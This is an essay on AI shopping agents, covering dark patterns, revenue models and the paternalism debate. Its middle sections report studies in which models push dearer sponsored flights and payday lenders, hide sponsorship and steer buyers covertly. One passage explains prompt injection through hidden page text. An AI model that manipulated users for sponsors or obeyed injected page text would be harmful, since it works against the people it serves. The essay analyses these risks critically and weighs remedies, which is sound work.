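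The evidence so far is mixed on how well obstruction, such as making it hard to cancel, works on agents. In principle it should be the weakest design against software, because an agent doesn't get bored clicking through screens of special offers. In Li and colleagues' shop, extra steps cut success by only 5 percentage points, although none of the tasks involved cancelling anything. But obstruction was the most effective type of dark pattern in Cuvin and colleagues' tests, working on agents at least 86% of the time, compared with 44% for people. Those agents could have kept going, but they took the easiest route to finishing the task. An agent would need an explicit instruction that the job isn't done until the company confirms the cancellation.

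Hidden fees, preselected extras and prominent placement still work on agents because they depend on what the agent checks before it stops looking. More thorough agents should therefore resist them better.

Claims that an agent can't check are harder to deal with. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI models two closely matched products and added a sentence to one of them, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". To measure what the claim was worth, they raised that product's price until the AI model chose it only half the time. Six of the claims and framings looked equally powerful at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of the choices, but they were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

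Paying more for a bestseller can be reasonable, because popularity can be a sign of quality, but the agent can't tell whether the claimed 10,000 customers exist. Models also paid a large premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which has no such justification because the two sentences give the same information. The full set of claims was tested only on GPT-4o, an old model, so newer ones may do better.

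An agent can also pass a dark pattern on to its user. If the agent asks Callum to confirm a free bet and repeats the bookmaker's countdown, he feels the same pressure as he would in the app. The agent should leave out the countdown unless it has checked that the offer really ends when the countdown does.

Some manipulation deliberately targets software. A page can contain text that a person would never notice but an AI model may treat as an instruction, for example to buy a different product or pass on private information. Ersoy and colleagues note that such attacks have rarely been documented in the real world, whereas dark patterns are everywhere. The attacks could do more damage, though, because they aim to replace the user's request altogether. Warnings in the agent's instructions are not a dependable defence, so limiting what a misled agent can do is safer. Callum's block on gambling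 payments would still hold if text on a page misled his agent into trying to place a bet, because the bank enforces the block and is not exposed to that text.

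## Will the agent serve the buyer or the seller?

A seller can turn an agent against its user by hiding text on a page, but paying the company that runs the agent is simpler. Callum's agent might detect every dark pattern in the delivery app and still never mention the dumplings in his freezer, because its maker earns money only when he orders.

### What each source of income rewards

A company can earn money from a purchasing agent in four main ways. The table uses invented rates to show what each would bring in on Tuesday night.

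| Source of income | Callum orders the £18 noodles | Callum eats the dumplings | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, £10 a month | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Keeping him subscribed |
| Commission, 10% of the price | £1.80 | £0 | Completed orders, especially expensive ones |
| Advertising, 20p per advert shown | 20p for each advert he sees | 20p for each advert he sees | Time spent shopping |
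| Retailer's own margin, 30% | £5.40 | £0 | Bigger baskets and fewer costly returns |

Callum orders about 17 takeaways a month and, on reflection, endorses roughly one in four. If the agent talked him out of the other 13, he would save £234 a month, less the cost of eating something else. If the agent's maker earned a 10% commission, it would lose about £23 of the £31 it made from his takeaways each month. The commission gives the maker a reason to help him find takeaways he likes, since he might otherwise switch to another agent, but no reason to ask whether he wants a takeaway at all.

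A subscription removes that conflict, but the maker would still profit if Callum forgot he was paying. It therefore has little reason to have the agent question its own fee the way it questions his other expenses. If annoying him on Tuesday night is likely to make him cancel, the maker also has a reason to please him then rather than serve the goals he set on Sunday. Charging him a share of the money he saves would instead give the maker too much reason to discourage spending. At 10%, it would earn £1.80 for talking him out of Friday's curry.

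Large AI companies combine several of these. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, adverts in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI also sells subscriptions, and when it introduced the adverts, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model how one dominant company would set the quality, advertising and price of each plan. Customers differ in θ (theta), a number from 0 to 1 for how much they value quality. Improving a cheap plan makes it more tempting to customers on dearer plans, so the company has to charge those customers less to keep them. Before production costs, a little more quality for customers at θ is therefore worth

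θ − (share of customers above θ) / (density of customers at θ)

If customers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5. A company with only subscription income would give that half of the market nothing useful. At θ = 0.4 the shortfall is 0.2, so the company would start serving these customers if serving them better brought in more than 0.2 in advertising income.

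Advertising can therefore pay for access for people who would otherwise get nothing, but it leaves some others worse off. In the model, plans with some adverts get worse, so subscribers to the ad-free plan are less likely to switch down and the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that in some settings consumers do best when a cap limits advertising without banning it. Their model counts the harm of adverts as less useful answers and leaves out purchases people later regret, so the best cap for an agent like Callum's would probably be tighter.

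### How far a paid chatbot can steer people

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant chose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to count as sponsored, then promoted those books in different ways. The experiments used chatbots running on five leading AI models.

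The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
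| Chatbot that argues for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argues for them but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement barely affected people, who chose sponsored books about as often as they would have at random (about 20%). The ACES experiments showed that placement strongly affects AI agents that make the choice themselves. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. The share of people choosing sponsored books rose sharply only when the chatbot argued for them. The labels and warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

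Participants could then give up their book for $1. Between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, with no clear difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants were about as attached to their choices as the others, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book. The books were free, so the result may not carry over to ordinary purchases, but it shows that people can readily pick a favourite among things they don't much want.

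Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the rest. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a chatbot can steer people, but not that the steering harmed them. A real sponsor might pay most to promote products that few people would choose on their own.

ChatGPT's adverts currently look more like the weak forms of promotion in the table. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI states that adverts do not influence the answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found the adverts below the answer and separate from it. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an advert talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. That is closer to the persuasive chatbot, although the user has chosen to click.

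### What models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors

The persuasive chatbots had instructions to sell. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models under milder instructions. Each model played the booking assistant of a travel site and was encouraged, but not required, to favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

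Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a user had already chosen another airline, models often suggested the sponsored one anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases.

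In another test, a user in financial trouble sought advice from a model instructed to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can receive such an instruction and still put the user's interests first.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also used only written instructions, while a company could train a model to favour sponsors.

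In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in May on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's request asking for a neutral table comparing every flight, and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero respectively.

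The table may explain only part of the effect, because the sentence also told the model how to choose. Without a table, asking the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship cut the rate to 2.4%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1%. Clear instructions worked better than a general appeal, as they did with dark patterns.

The same twelve models promoted payday lenders in 1,158 of 1,200 attempts. Maier, Sopa and colleagues argue that a comparison table would not help these borrowers, because someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around, but they tested the table only on flights. A table of lenders would also leave out the option of not borrowing. Callum could ask for a table with a row for eating what he has, at a cost of £0. Nobody has tested whether this works, but it would at least let him compare the dumplings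 with the noodles.

The replication also varied how much the travel site would earn. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model's recommendations depended on whether the user could afford the flight and hardly at all on the commission. That would do little to help Callum, who can afford almost any single takeaway.

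### Do shoppers end up with better purchases?

Choosing a more expensive flight that is no better is clearly a mistake, but people often pay more for something better. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search. Others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward expensive items within the budget.

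The chatbot users spent more, and those with the modified ChatGPT spent over €1 more on average. They did not buy items with better Amazon ratings. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the chatbots showing people more well-known brands and fewer bestsellers. The modified version also used slightly warmer language. It asked one person shopping for a black T-shirt, "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?"

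Ratings are a crude measure of quality, since they don't show whether a shirt will last. Still, ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending without being told to, so removing a commission may not be enough to make an agent careful with its user's money. Everyone in the task was also asked to buy something, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would tell a person with ten black T-shirts not to buy another.

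A much larger experiment had a more encouraging result. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, studied 132,199 customers of an Asian livestream shopping platform over five days in February 2021. About half of them, chosen at random, had access to an assistant that answered questions about products, discounts and orders while the presenter was selling. These customers placed 3.00% more orders and spent 10.95% more than the others, but their return rate was 12.55% lower.

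If customers placed 1,000 orders and returned 100 without the assistant, they would place 1,030 and return about 90 with it, so they would keep 940 purchases instead of 900. Livestream presenters tend to talk fast and emphasise a product's good points, and an assistant can fill in what they leave out. In a separate experiment, 150 people watched a video of a livestream with or without the assistant. Those who saw it in use felt less uncertain and more confident about buying, though they also found it more of an interruption.

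The platform owned this assistant, so a seller's agent doesn't have to make its customers worse off. Returns cost sellers money, which gives sellers a reason to help customers avoid unsuitable products. That incentive ends once a customer is content enough to keep the product.

### What returns show about regret

A lower return rate suggests that fewer products disappointed their buyers, but returns are only a rough guide to regret. Suppose 100 people buy a jacket and 20 of them later regret buying it. Ten of those 20 return it, and so do two other people who got the wrong size, for a total of 12 returns. The table shows two ways an assistant could reduce the number of returns without reducing regret.

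| | Regret buying it | Return it out of regret | Return it for size | Total returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Assistant gives better sizing advice | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Assistant reassures doubtful buyers | 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Returns fall by 17% in both cases, but better sizing advice helps the buyers, while reassurance leaves two more people with a jacket they regret. The livestream experiment can't separate these explanations from a real fall in regret. It also can't show whether customers would endorse the extra 3% of orders, especially as it lasted only five days.

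The choice between a book and a dollar comes closer to measuring what an agent needs to know, because people could take the dollar without mailing a parcel or filling out a form. A researcher could similarly offer a few randomly chosen shoppers money to give a product back a week after they bought it. This would still miss people who had grown used to something they would have been better off without.

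### Remedies for an agent that never suggests buying nothing

Suppose Callum's agent reports every price accurately, discloses its commission and never recommends a bad restaurant over a good one. Its answers are all honest, but it never suggests that he skip the takeaway, and he still spends £234 a month on meals he doesn't endorse.

It isn't clear how common this is. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 real exchanges from 2023 to 2025 in which people asked AI assistants for help with a purchase. The assistants never advised dropping or postponing the purchase. But 38 of the exchanges were about accommodation, and a traveller who asks for a hotel usually needs one. The sample came from a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, and a single AI assistant classified the exchanges. Tannenbaum also cites a July 2026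 survey in which 57.5% of American AI users said they had decided against a purchase because of information from a chatbot, although some may have bought something else.

The most ambitious remedy is a duty of loyalty, a legal or contractual obligation to put the client's interests before one's own. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, point out that the law already imposes such duties on human agents. For example, an estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. Owens and Law would require an AI agent to find the cheapest flight that meets the user's criteria rather than the one that pays the agent's maker most.

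Callum's agent could pass that test every night, because it finds him the best noodles that meet his criteria. The duty would cover his case only if his interests included goals he had stated earlier, so it matters who defines those interests. A contract could make the duty fairly concrete by requiring the agent, when a purchase conflicts with a goal the user has recorded, to mention the conflict once and include not buying among the options. Callum could check compliance with that requirement much more easily than with a general promise to act in his interests.

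A company could also accept the duty and fail to carry it out. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A court would therefore need to look at what an agent recommended, and not only at its instructions. Owens and Law argue that companies shouldn't release agents they don't understand well enough to make loyal.

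Disclosure is easier to require, but the evidence that it works is poor. Labels made little difference in the book experiment. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points, and its influence was just as strong when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

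Some disclosures never reach the buyer. Agents often use outside tools to search for products, and in November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues checked more than 100,000 of these tool services for adverts. Only 0.57% showed any sign of them, but few of the adverts found (9.3%) were explicitly labelled "sponsored". Even then, the label goes to the AI model, which may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag that the user's app would display whatever the model writes. The tag would show Callum who paid for the noodle listing, but it wouldn't remind him of the dumplings.

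Independent auditors could detect whether an agent leaves out advice to wait or not buy. They would create test users with savings goals, have them ask for things that conflict with those goals, and count how often the agent mentions either option. They would also need to include ordinary requests, because otherwise an agent could score well by questioning every purchase.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, show why such audits must use the product that consumers see. They put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the public websites and through the interfaces that software developers use. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT had only 12% of their cited websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini had 15%. Recommendations also often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a single answer is weak evidence.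 The researchers used sessions with no history, but an audit of Callum's agent would need weeks of simulated history to give the agent goals to remember. Europe is a likely place for such audits to start, because in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings obligations to undergo independent audits and give researchers access.

An agent funded by its users or by a charity would lose no commission when Callum ate the dumplings. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) found that people chose options of higher expected value when the algorithm recommending them served only their preferences. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, distinguishes agents that work for people from agents that work on them. Its *Building Consumer Agency* imagines a "personal consumer advocate" for everyone, which would understand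 its user's goals and could also spot patterns across many consumers.

Changing who pays removes a reason for the agent not to suggest buying nothing, but the designers would still have to build in that option. User fees would also exclude people who won't pay much for quality, as subscriptions do in the model by Ji and colleagues. A charity could avoid this by funding the agent, if it could raise the money.

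Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want users to control their own agents, running them on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Otherwise, they expect the big platforms to dominate because these companies already have the users and the data. Platforms could also make their services work best with their own agents, as legal scholars such as Rory Van Loo foresaw. To prevent this, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and independent AI models, common technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms shutting out competitors.

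Running the agent at home would keep the record of Callum's weak moments from bookmakers and prevent travel sites and delivery apps from adding sales instructions to the agent. He could also tell it to list what's in his freezer before any restaurant. But the agent would still read sellers' pages and use outside tools that may contain adverts. Full control would also let him delete the freezer instruction at 11.20 on Tuesday night, so he would still need a restriction he can't lift on the spot.

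## Who should decide what counts as a good purchase?

Any restriction that Callum can't lift at 11.20 on a Tuesday night reflects somebody's judgement about which purchases are bad for him. He could write the rule himself on Sunday, keep the one that came with the agent, adopt one from a charity, or live under one that the law imposes. The less of the rule he writes himself, the closer the agent comes to paternalism, which philosophers and economists were debating long before AI purchasing agents existed.

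### Correcting means and choosing ends

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, not for the adults' own good. One of his reasons was that people care most about their own well-being and know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders rely on general assumptions that may not fit the case.

Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, points out that Mill was writing about coercion and said little about milder influences, such as warning signs. Mill also allowed exceptions, such as letting a bystander hold back someone about to cross a dangerous bridge if there is no way to warn them.

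Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a milder form of paternalism, "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards choices that should improve their lives but leaves them free to choose otherwise. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares it to a satnav. The driver chooses the destination, and the device works out a route that the driver can ignore. He calls this paternalism about means rather than ends.

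An agent can correct Callum's means without choosing his ends, for example by finding him the same electricity on a cheaper tariff. It would be choosing his ends if it decided he should care less about football and more about property. Trade-offs between his ends are harder to classify. He wants both a flat and a social life, and finding a better way to get either doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Hausman quotes Julian Le Grand and Bill New, who hold that the balance between a person's ends is also up to that person. On this view, Callum's savings target should stay at £600 a month if that is what he wants, even if a financial adviser would prefer £700.

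Robert Sugden, an economist who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, objects to the satnav example. He argues that if a satnav is paternalistic, then so are road atlases and car mechanics, and the word loses its meaning. Under Hausman's more useful definition, a policy is paternalistic if it aims to benefit people by replacing their decision, on a matter that is properly theirs, with the policymaker's. An agent that holds a bet because Callum asked it to on Sunday is closer to a hired mechanic, but one that holds it because its developer thinks betting is foolish is paternalistic, even if both show the same message.

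### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that they use this phrase in two ways. Sometimes it means that the people concerned actually agree, as when Thaler took away a bowl of cashews that was spoiling his dinner guests' appetites and they thanked him. At other times, it refers to the judgement people would make with complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. This second sense covers many more cases, but the judgement is hypothetical. Sugden describes Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes he eats sensibly. An expert may be right that Bill should eat less fat, but Bill doesn't think so.

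Sugden also doubts that people who ignore expert advice usually blame their self-control. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight, why she chooses cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist it. But she might also say that she doesn't want to live to a great age, that the experts will soon change their minds, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. Some of these reasons are poor, but only the first admits a mistake that a helper could claim to correct for her.

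In reply, Sunstein separates three kinds of case. A nudge may help people do what they already want, as when text messages remind a heart patient to take his medicine. It may help with a weakness people recognise in themselves, as with a smoker who wishes he could quit. Or it may create the preference it satisfies. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't switch, but she would have liked an expensive plan with broad cover just as much if that had been the default.

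Mary's own judgement can't show which default is better, because she would approve of either. Sunstein accepts this, and in such cases he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. He thinks the test is still useful because it rules out defaults that people end up disliking.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that people who approve of a nudge afterwards may later change their minds. He uses another of Sunstein's examples, in which Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses the benefits. If Thomas then reads a website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgement depends on how the options are described, so we can't use it to decide how a doctor should describe them.

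Sugden's objection matters for any agent that comes with ready-made rules. Suppose one version of Callum's agent allows two takeaways a week and another allows four, and he would be content with either. If 90% of users said they were happy with their limit, we still couldn't tell which limit is better. The developer could have picked four because it earns commission on takeaways and still truthfully report that users approve.

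Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people recognise a self-control problem in themselves. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% said they had one. Sugden objects that the question covered any problem, large or small, in any part of life, and that its opening words told respondents that many people believe they have one. He prefers to look at what people do, and cites a news report about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers. They used its "panic button" to lock their accounts about 3,000 times a week, which amounts to at most 6% of customers in a year. The share who recognise a problem could well be higher, since people often refuse commitments that would help them, and locking an account also stops the bets they enjoy.

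### Sunstein's case for choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) expands on the argument for choice engines he made in an earlier article that year. He begins with measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would pay about $1 to avoid seeing them. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. A measure can therefore improve average behaviour and still make many people worse off. An AI tool could give each kind of help only to the people who benefit from it.

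A choice engine could also account for costs and savings that buyers tend to ignore. Sunstein gives the example of a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. The engine could ask buyers what they care about, then label one car "Best For You" and let them see the others.

A moderately paternalistic choice engine discourages a bad option with information, extra clicks and "are you sure?" questions. Sunstein calls these "light patterns", the helpful counterpart of dark patterns. A highly paternalistic engine forbids the option or makes it extremely hard to choose. Sunstein wants consumers to have a high degree of freedom because people value different things, but he treats this as a presumption that strong evidence of serious self-harm could override.

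*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) connects this proposal to Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice partly because choosers know things that others don't. Sunstein argues that choice engines can supply missing information and correct biases while respecting people's autonomy and dignity, partly because they can be tailored to each person. His *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* adds that people also choose whether to choose. If Callum would rather let the agent pick his washing-up liquid, forcing him to compare brands would be paternalistic because it would override his wishes.

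Sunstein warns that a choice engine might rely on crude facts such as age and income, share human biases, or have new ones that nobody can anticipate. He also warns that its owner might exploit customers instead of helping them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques along with some ethical cautions. He writes in *Liberal AI* that illiberal AI is already "in place". He wants legal safeguards, possibly including limits on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

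### What a planner cannot know

Most of Sunstein's warnings concern choice engines that work badly or serve someone else, but other objections apply even to a competent, honest one. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) adapt Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. To improve people's choices by their own standards, a policymaker would need to know what they truly prefer, how large their biases are, what they already do to counter them, how the biases interact and how people will react to help. All of this varies from person to person.

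Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29% of people were present-biased about money, while 37% had the opposite bias, giving the future too much weight. For food, the figures were 15% and 7%. An agent that assumed everyone saves too little could therefore push more people in the wrong direction than the right one.

People's own methods of self-control are also easy to miss. Rizzo and Whitman describe a dieter who allows herself dessert at weekends, and who may appear to be breaking her diet when she is following it. An agent given Callum's budget but not his routine could likewise wrongly treat Friday's curry as a lapse.

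Two biases can also offset each other. Suppose an evening class takes 8 in effort from Callum now and brings him a benefit of 12 later, measured on the same scale. His present bias (β = 0.6) makes the benefit feel like 7.2 on the night, so he stays at home. But if he is overconfident and expects a benefit of 15, it feels like 9 and he goes. An agent that corrected only his overconfidence would talk him out of a class that is worth 4 to him overall.

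A personal agent avoids some of these problems. It doesn't need one rule for everyone, it can see how Callum reacts, and it can ask him about the desserts and the curry. Rizzo and Whitman contrast uniform policies with the remedies people devise for their own problems, and an agent following Callum's instructions is closer to such a remedy. But no amount of data will show which of his inconsistent choices is the true one. Rizzo and Whitman warned in 2009 that policymakers who lack the knowledge to serve people's preferences will tend to substitute their own, and this warning also applies to developers.

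### Control over one's own choices

Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a 2010 essay by Hausman and Welch, who define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge can reduce this control without removing any options. Suppose a government could make people brush their teeth by flashing hidden messages during television programmes. Hausman and Welch think this might be a greater threat to liberty, in a broad sense, than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver knows about the law and decides to obey it, but the viewer never gets to consider the message.

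The gentlest response from an agent is therefore not always the most respectful. If the agent refuses a £50 bet under a rule that Callum knows about, he can still think what he likes about the bet and the rule. Quietly moving the noodles to the second page is gentler, but it influences his decision without giving him anything to disagree with.

Sunstein usually answers that some influence is unavoidable, since an agent has to list something first. Hausman and Welch agree that unavoidable influence is permissible, but they distinguish an accidental order from one designed to produce a particular choice. They are more comfortable with cooling-off periods and with requiring people to choose, because these counteract mistakes without favouring any option. An agent could follow their advice by asking Callum to set his own takeaway limit instead of suggesting one.

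The Cosmos Institute trains technologists in philosophy. *Brave New Nudge*, its reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that a choice engine is most dangerous when it works well. Mill also valued choosing because it exercises people's judgement, which improves with use. If the engine is usually right, its users have good reason to stop checking it. Their own judgement then gets worse, which gives them even more reason to rely on the engine.

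Sunstein's engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, but somebody has to decide which of their inclinations are biases and which are preferences. The Cosmos Institute thinks the engine will decide. It expects users to gradually come to want what the engine recommends and to feel that they are becoming more rational. They would get more of what they want but have less say in what that is, and measures of satisfaction would record only the improvement. People used to deferring to an honest engine would also be easy targets for a dishonest one.

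The most serious objection to a loyal agent is that people who rely on it may lose the ability to decide what matters to them, though the evidence for this is indirect. The essay cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. The study shows that help can interfere with learning, but it doesn't show that people lose the ability to decide what matters to them.

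Mill's argument also applies to some purchases more than others. Callum learns little by comparing printer ink and exercises little judgement when he chases a loss, but he does exercise judgement on Sunday, when he decides how much fun to give up for a flat. The agent could take over buying the ink and restrain the betting but leave Sunday's decision to him, asking for his own rules before it proposes any. It could also offer what opponents of paternalism call a "boost", which improves people's ability to choose for themselves. For example, it could teach him to calculate the average loss on a bet, then let him work out the next one himself.

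### Four possible standard-setters

The standard could come from Callum, from the developer's default settings, from a third party he chooses, such as a consumer group or a clinician, or from the state.

| Who sets it | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows their own aims best, but may misjudge odds and self-control | Bears the costs, though often later | To themselves | Very easy, sometimes too easy |
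| Developer | Sees what millions of people do, but not what they endorse | Wants revenue and loyal customers | Weak without legal duties | Possible, but people tend to keep defaults |
| Chosen third party | Expert in one area, and a clinician may know the person | Wants to protect its reputation, so may be too cautious | To members or a professional body | Fairly easy, by choosing another |
| State | Has data on populations, but little on individuals | Faces voters and lobbyists | To courts and voters | Hardest |

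Callum has the best claim to set the goals, and the others can help him find better ways to reach them. The developer is in the weakest position to set them. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the criticism that government nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control. A developer's defaults can be just as inconspicuous, and users can't vote the developer out.

Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, accepts that government officials may ignore differences between people, give in to private interests or make the same mistakes as everyone else. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues that the case for bans and mandates is stronger when all or most people make the same mistake, while nudges are often better when people differ. Law is therefore a good way to deal with hidden fees, which hardly anyone wants to pay by accident, but a bad way to limit takeaway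 orders, because people differ in how much takeaway they want.

A sensible division of labour would have consumer groups and clinicians publish sets of rules that people could adopt, edit and drop. A user might start with a debt charity's rules on betting, then raise one limit and delete another. The developer would set few defaults and disclose them, and the state would enforce honesty and ban the worst practices.

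### Betting, drinking, giving and small treats

Gambling is a fairly easy case for sharing authority between the consumer and a regulator. Bettors know how much they enjoy a match with money on it, but frequent bettors tend to be wrong about their returns. A regulator could require every agent to show the average loss and respect gambling blocks, while bettors decide how much to spend. A developer that earns commission from bookmakers should have no part in setting their limits.

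Expertise is more relevant to alcohol, but it covers only part of the decision. Hausman says policymakers can know that smoking harms health on average without knowing that it is the wrong choice for a particular person, and the same is true of drinking. Asking the public won't settle the matter either. A third paper with the title *Better off, as judged by themselves* cites a review of attitudes to government health measures, which found that support was highest among people who didn't do what the measures targeted. If a developer polled all its users about a sensible wine limit, people who don't drink would help set it for people who do. A patient with liver disease might reasonably ask a doctor to set the limit, but someone who likes wine with dinner doesn't need to.

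Religious giving shows why a standard of financial health isn't enough. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to her church and has almost no pension. An agent that considers only money would treat her gift like an expensive subscription she never uses. Hausman argues that liberal paternalists must stay neutral between reasonable views of a good life. He gives the example of doctors who save an unconscious Jehovah's Witness with a blood transfusion, acting for the patient's good but rejecting the patient's own ends.

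The agent can still help with how she gives. It can check that the money reaches the church, claim any tax relief and warn her if a preacher falsely promises that donors will get their money back. It shouldn't tell her to put the pension first unless she has asked for advice on that choice. Her church isn't a neutral adviser on the amount either, since it receives the money.

A developer could most easily mistake its own tastes for reason when judging a poor household's small luxuries. Suppose a mother has £30 a week left after bills and spends £4 of it on coffee and cake every Saturday. An agent that flags any purchase above a tenth of spare income would question her every week, since £4 is 13% of £30. It would never question a lawyer who buys the same coffee and cake with £500 to spare, even if the mother values hers more.

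Learning from well-informed shoppers could make this worse. Rizzo and Whitman point out that people who know more about finance also tend to earn more, so their choices partly reflect having money to spare. Poorer people with the same knowledge might still choose to save less. General rules about health can also fail in individual cases. Hausman accepts that health usually matters more than sweets, but he imagines Mortimer, who has just lost his job and may need the comfort of chocolate cake. The agent should ask the mother which treats she wants to protect before it looks for savings. Any charity that writes rules for poor households should have people from those households help write them.

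### Children, addiction and harm to others

Mill meant his principle for adults. A child is still working out what to care about, so an agent can't treat a ten-year-old's goals as settled, and a parent has to decide most of what counts as a good purchase. But the Cosmos Institute's objection is especially strong for children, because they learn to handle money partly by wasting some. An agent could block £80 of game credits but let the child spend £5 badly. Parents' authority should also shrink as the child grows up. A parent should be able to use the agent to stop a 16-year-old from gambling, but not from buying books about another religion.

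When someone is addicted, it is hard to tell whether a purchase is voluntary. Hausman quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. By this reasoning, an agent could more easily justify briefly delaying a purchase than permanently banning it. Hausman adds that outsiders can tell that people in a rage or a panic are likely to choose badly, even if the outsiders don't know what the right choice would be. Similarly, the agent can treat the minutes after a loss as a bad time to bet without judging betting itself.

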